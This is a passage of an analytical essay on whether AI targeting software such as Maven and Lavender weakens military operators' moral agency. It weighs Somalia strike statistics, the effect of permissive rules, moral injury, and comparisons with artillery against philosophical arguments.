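He also accepts that militaries train their systems on poor data, but points out that soldiers' training has the same weakness, because no exercise can cover every situation or make a soldier believe he is about to die.

Heller is right to make a side-by-side comparison, which Schwarz and Renic call unproductive. Anyone who values moral agency as a restraint is claiming that people with more of it behave better, and only a comparison can show that. But his point about training works against him in Mara's case. Because she is in no danger at work, an exercise can resemble her job very closely, and an army could train her more realistically than it can train an infantryman.

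Heller's other main argument is that the law itself mostly follows a "machine logic". It depends on things people can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, because soldiers are bad at reading minds. A soldier who wants to surrender is not surrendering until he shows it. By this reasoning, the message to the brother does not protect Mara's man. But software like Lavender exists largely because the fighters it looks for wear no uniform. It has to infer their status from phone records and contacts, so it lacks the visible signs that Heller's argument relies on. Heller does grant that some cases need human judgment, such as one involving two boys with toy guns.

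The law is also only a minimum. Heller thinks that when soldiers spare people they may lawfully kill, the unintended consequences tend to make war less humane overall. A man Mara spares might indeed attack a market next week. But she only wanted to wait a day to find out whether he would give himself up. Heller says he wants to minimize unnecessary suffering among combatants, and killing a man who is about to leave the fight looks unnecessary.

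He says less about decision-support software, but he considers it an open question whether it helps or hampers its users. In his view, automation bias is a problem only when the recommendation is inaccurate, and a person who overrules an accurate one is more likely to be at fault. That view is reasonable for identification, but it leaves out cases like Mara's, in which the software has correctly identified a fighter and the doubt is about whether to kill him now.

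### Somalia before and after Maven

An analysis from November 2026 compares strikes before and after an AI targeting system arrived, which is roughly the kind of evidence Heller asks for. Manson reports that in December 2017 Project Maven's computer vision reached an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Airwars' records of alleged American strikes before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the figures.

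| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier average per strike. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the last row, from about nine harmful strikes out of 64 in the first period to a little over 30 out of 153 in the second, is small enough that it could well be chance.

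The counts are uncertain. In 2025 Common Dreams cited an Airwars estimate that American forces had killed between 92 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007. The two periods in the new analysis already add up to at least 104 deaths, so Airwars has presumably added cases or changed how it counts them.

Several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of the analysis that Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, accepts that these changes contributed.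 The article says that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

Early Maven was unreliable in places. Manson reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers had first trained them on drone footage from there. An official who worked on Maven told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". If commanders cared less about mistakes in Somalia, they may have both tried out new software there and tolerated more civilian deaths. Software use and civilian deaths would then have risen together even if the software did no harm.

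The analysis found no evidence for advocates' claim that AI made strikes safer. A spokesperson for Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. No one can rule that out, because the effects of Maven and the looser rules can't be separated, and the looser rules might have killed even more people without Maven. The figures also don't measure what operators noticed or felt, so they can't show that weakened moral agency killed anyone.

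### Rules or software

The Somalia figures raise a wider objection, that permissive rules explain the conduct critics blame on software. Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026) argues that AI only helps governments do what they have long wanted, and is not itself the danger. On this view, operators approve doubtful strikes because their commanders allow and expect it, and they would do the same with paper files.

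Later events in Somalia fit this well. By the journalist Dave DeCamp's count in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), the United States carried out 63 strikes there in 2019, 51 during President Biden's four-year term, and 124 in 2025, after Trump returned to office and lifted the restrictions again. The available reports do not establish whether the military kept using Maven in Somalia under Biden. But the number of strikes has followed the president's rules much more closely than it has followed advances in AI, which continued throughout.

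A 2018 strike in Somalia shows how little an operator's diligence can matter under loose rules. American forces announced that they had killed five terrorists near the town of El Buur. The Intercept (2019) reported that the dead included a woman and a child, and that the military took a year to admit it. The Pentagon's own investigation, described by the Pulitzer Center (2023), found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. If so, following them more carefully would not have saved the woman or the child.

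Commanders also set the limits in Gaza. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary in which Israeli intelligence officers describe using AI to find and kill Palestinians. The title comes from the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which officers in this war received as a number from their superiors. The Israeli military denies the allegations and is investigating the leak of classified material to the filmmakers.

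The objection is mostly right about where permission comes from, but rules and software can multiply each other's effects. A general's permission to attack every member of an armed group, for example, has little effect until the army has a list of members. Suppose an army prepares and strikes 10 targets a day by hand, and its rules lead to one bystander death per strike. Looser rules that lead to three deaths per strike would raise the daily toll from 10 to 30. Software that produces 100 targets a day would raise it from 10 to 100 under the old rules. Both changes together would raise it to 300, and it makes little sense to attribute a share of that toll to the rules alone.

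This argument, though, is about the number of deaths, and it would hold even if every operator's conscience worked perfectly. To defend the claim about moral agency, the critics would need to show that operators who work by hand push back against permissive rules more often than operators who use the software. The officers who worked on Gaza before 2023 did discuss each target more, but their rules required it.

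### Sparing soldiers the burden

One way to test whether moral agency matters for its own sake is to compare two hypothetical units that carry out exactly the same strikes. Every target is lawful, and the same bystanders die. In one unit, the operators understand each time that they are ending a life and would stop if they saw a reason to. In the other, they treat the strikes as items to clear from a queue. Many people will feel that something is worse in the second unit, although nobody outside it is worse off.

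Some defenders of autonomous weapons think the second unit is better. The philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, suggest that these weapons can relieve soldiers "from the burden of killing" and so spare them the risk of moral injury. The weapons would not need to be good at ethics to do this. Critics should take this humane argument seriously, because a country that sends people to kill on its behalf owes them some protection from what killing does to them.

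Whether it is good for software to reduce operators' moral injury depends on how it does so. Preventing wrongful deaths would be a good way. Drone personnel who had been involved in more events in which bystanders died had more symptoms of distress, so fewer such deaths should mean healthier crews. But software could also reduce moral injury by keeping operators from noticing what they have done. If Mara never opens the message to the brother, she won't lie awake over it, but the man will still be dead, and her better sleep will be a sign that she hasn't noticed what she did.

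Cappuccio and colleagues were writing about weapons that attack without a person's approval. With decision support, someone still approves each strike, and she can escape the burden only if she comes to feel that the act was not really hers. Even that relief may not last, because an operator who felt nothing at the time could learn a year later who had been in the house, and she would then also have to live with not having checked.

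The opposing view is that feeling the burden is part of taking a life seriously. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort him, but we would think there was something wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Schwarz and Renic similarly argue that killing in war has a moral weight that only a human being can experience, and that an army loses that weight when it hands the decision to a machine.

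Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, explain why detached killing might matter to the person who dies. They suppose that soldiers on both sides make a kind of contract, in which each gives up his right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. A machine cannot understand that value because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. They argue that a commander who sends one to kill therefore breaks the contract and disrespects the enemy.

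This theory would not condemn decision support, because Mara is a person who can understand the value of a life. To condemn it, the critics would have to add that she must exercise that understanding each time. That condition seems too strict, since an infantryman who shoots on reflex in a firefight does not meet it either. The theory also assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, which many philosophers dispute. Skerker and colleagues present the theory mainly as an explanation of why people find killer robots grotesque, and they take no position on whether it outweighs good consequences.

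They also identify a problem for anyone who thinks soldiers must kill for the right reasons. A machine has no reasons, so it cannot kill for either right or wrong ones. If most soldiers acted from hatred, this concern about motives would favor replacing them with machines. Similarly, a numb operator who approves a strike without thinking may be no worse, as far as motives go, than one who approves it with pleasure.

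The idea of a burden combines attention before the decision with distress afterward. Attention means seeing that the file is about a man and being ready to stop if it contains a reason to. A good surgeon gives the patient her full attention without being upset during the operation, and nobody thinks she respects the patient less. Mara can likewise owe the man attention without owing him distress. An army could therefore try to protect its operators from distress, through shorter shifts and good care, while still demanding that they look at what they are doing. Williams' example of the driver suggests that a decent person will still feel some distress, but that is no reason to want them to feel more.

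Even operators' attention has limited value. Suppose a unit that simply clears its queue of targets kills 10 bystanders in a month and a more thoughtful unit kills 12. It would be hard to justify the two additional deaths to the victims' families on the grounds that the operators were thoughtful. Heller makes this point against everyone who would reject autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. The intrinsic value of moral agency could be a reason to choose between two methods that do about equally well, or to accept some loss of speed, but it is hard to believe that it could justify many deaths. In practice, militaries publish too little for anyone to know which of two methods kills fewer people, so the choice is seldom that clear.

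### What artillery and bombing already did

Artillery crews have fired at people they could not see for more than a century, and most people accept artillery as a normal part of war. Skerker and colleagues note that several common complaints about autonomous weapons also apply to other long-range weapons. The person who authorizes the attack may not know who will die, or may have no relationship with the victims. If this is acceptable for a gunner, it is hard to see why software would make it unacceptable.

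Heller gives older examples of people killing without knowing whom. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a place where enemies might be hiding, so they choose a location rather than a person. The American military's CAPTOR naval mine waits underwater and releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Schwarz and Renic reply that newer systems will have far more autonomy, and that a soldier who fires into a treeline still understands that he may be killing someone. They agree that the moral problem is not entirely new but say that AI intensifies it.

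The comparison is even less favorable to the critics for decision support. Mara has the man's name, his contacts and a message he wrote to his brother, while a gunner has only coordinates. She could know more about the man she kills than artillerymen have known about their targets, and a complete file gives her reasons for mercy that a gunner could not have had.

But the objection shows only that detached killing is old, not that it was ever harmless. Glover, whose history Dawes retells, argues that the Allies reached Hiroshima by steps, each of which seemed tolerable beside the last. Blockading cities to put pressure on civilians made it easier to accept bombing that was at first fairly targeted, then the burning of whole cities, and finally the atomic bomb. Someone who finds this convincing will not be reassured to hear that AI targeting is only a little more detached than what came before.

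Critics who object to AI targeting because it detaches operators from killing, but who accept artillery, still have to explain how the two differ. Those who reject both are consistent, but their objection is to modern war in general, and banning the software would leave most of what they object to in place.

### What AI would have to add

Distance, divided work, quotas and permissive rules all existed before AI. The charge is specific to AI only if the software affects operators in a way that these factors do not on their own.

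AI targeting software might make detached killing worse because its target scores answer the question the operator is supposed to be asking. No earlier weapon did that, but human colleagues always have, so the charge would need evidence that people defer to software more readily than to another person. The experiments so far count against this, since American cadets changed their answers about equally often for human and machine advisers. Analysts who have relied on good software for a year might behave differently, but nobody has tested them.

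Software can also find targets that people would have missed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was directed at his compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had not noticed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, says the three men inside were farm laborers on their way home. His two friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review. Without Maven, the men might have driven past unseen. But the commander had to decide in the middle of a raid, and there is no evidence that the software made him less careful than if a soldier had spotted the vehicle.

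A more distinctive change is in scale. Bombardment could kill thousands of people without anyone choosing them one by one, but choosing an individual to kill used to take analysts a long time. With AI, an army can choose individuals at something like the speed of a bombardment. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, examines what drives civilian harm in current wars. In its foreword, Jan Egeland warns that AI can generate targets faster than people can validate them, though he sees AI as part of a wider pattern in which armies often attack civilians deliberately.

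This scale could mislead operators in a way that artillery does not. An officer who approves 90 names in half an hour has a file and a recorded decision for each one, so he could easily believe that someone had considered every case, while a gunner knows that he has considered none. Researchers could ask both groups how confident they are that their targets deserved to die. If officers who approve names are more confident than officers who shell a grid square, AI would have added a false sense of having judged.

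AI also reduces the number of people whose cooperation a commander needs. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used software that let 20 people do the work of 2,000. A commander would still need those 20 to cooperate, whereas Arendt thought robot soldiers would remove the need for human cooperation. If one person in a hundred would openly object to an unlawful campaign, a staff of 2,000 would include about 20 objectors, but a staff of 20 would have only about an 18 percent chance of including any.

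That effect would remain even if the critics' first premise were false and the software did not weaken anyone's moral agency. It depends on staff seeing enough of the campaign to object, though, and many of those 2,000 people probably saw very little. Armies could measure the effect by recording objections from targeting staff and checking whether the number per thousand targets falls when they cut the staff.
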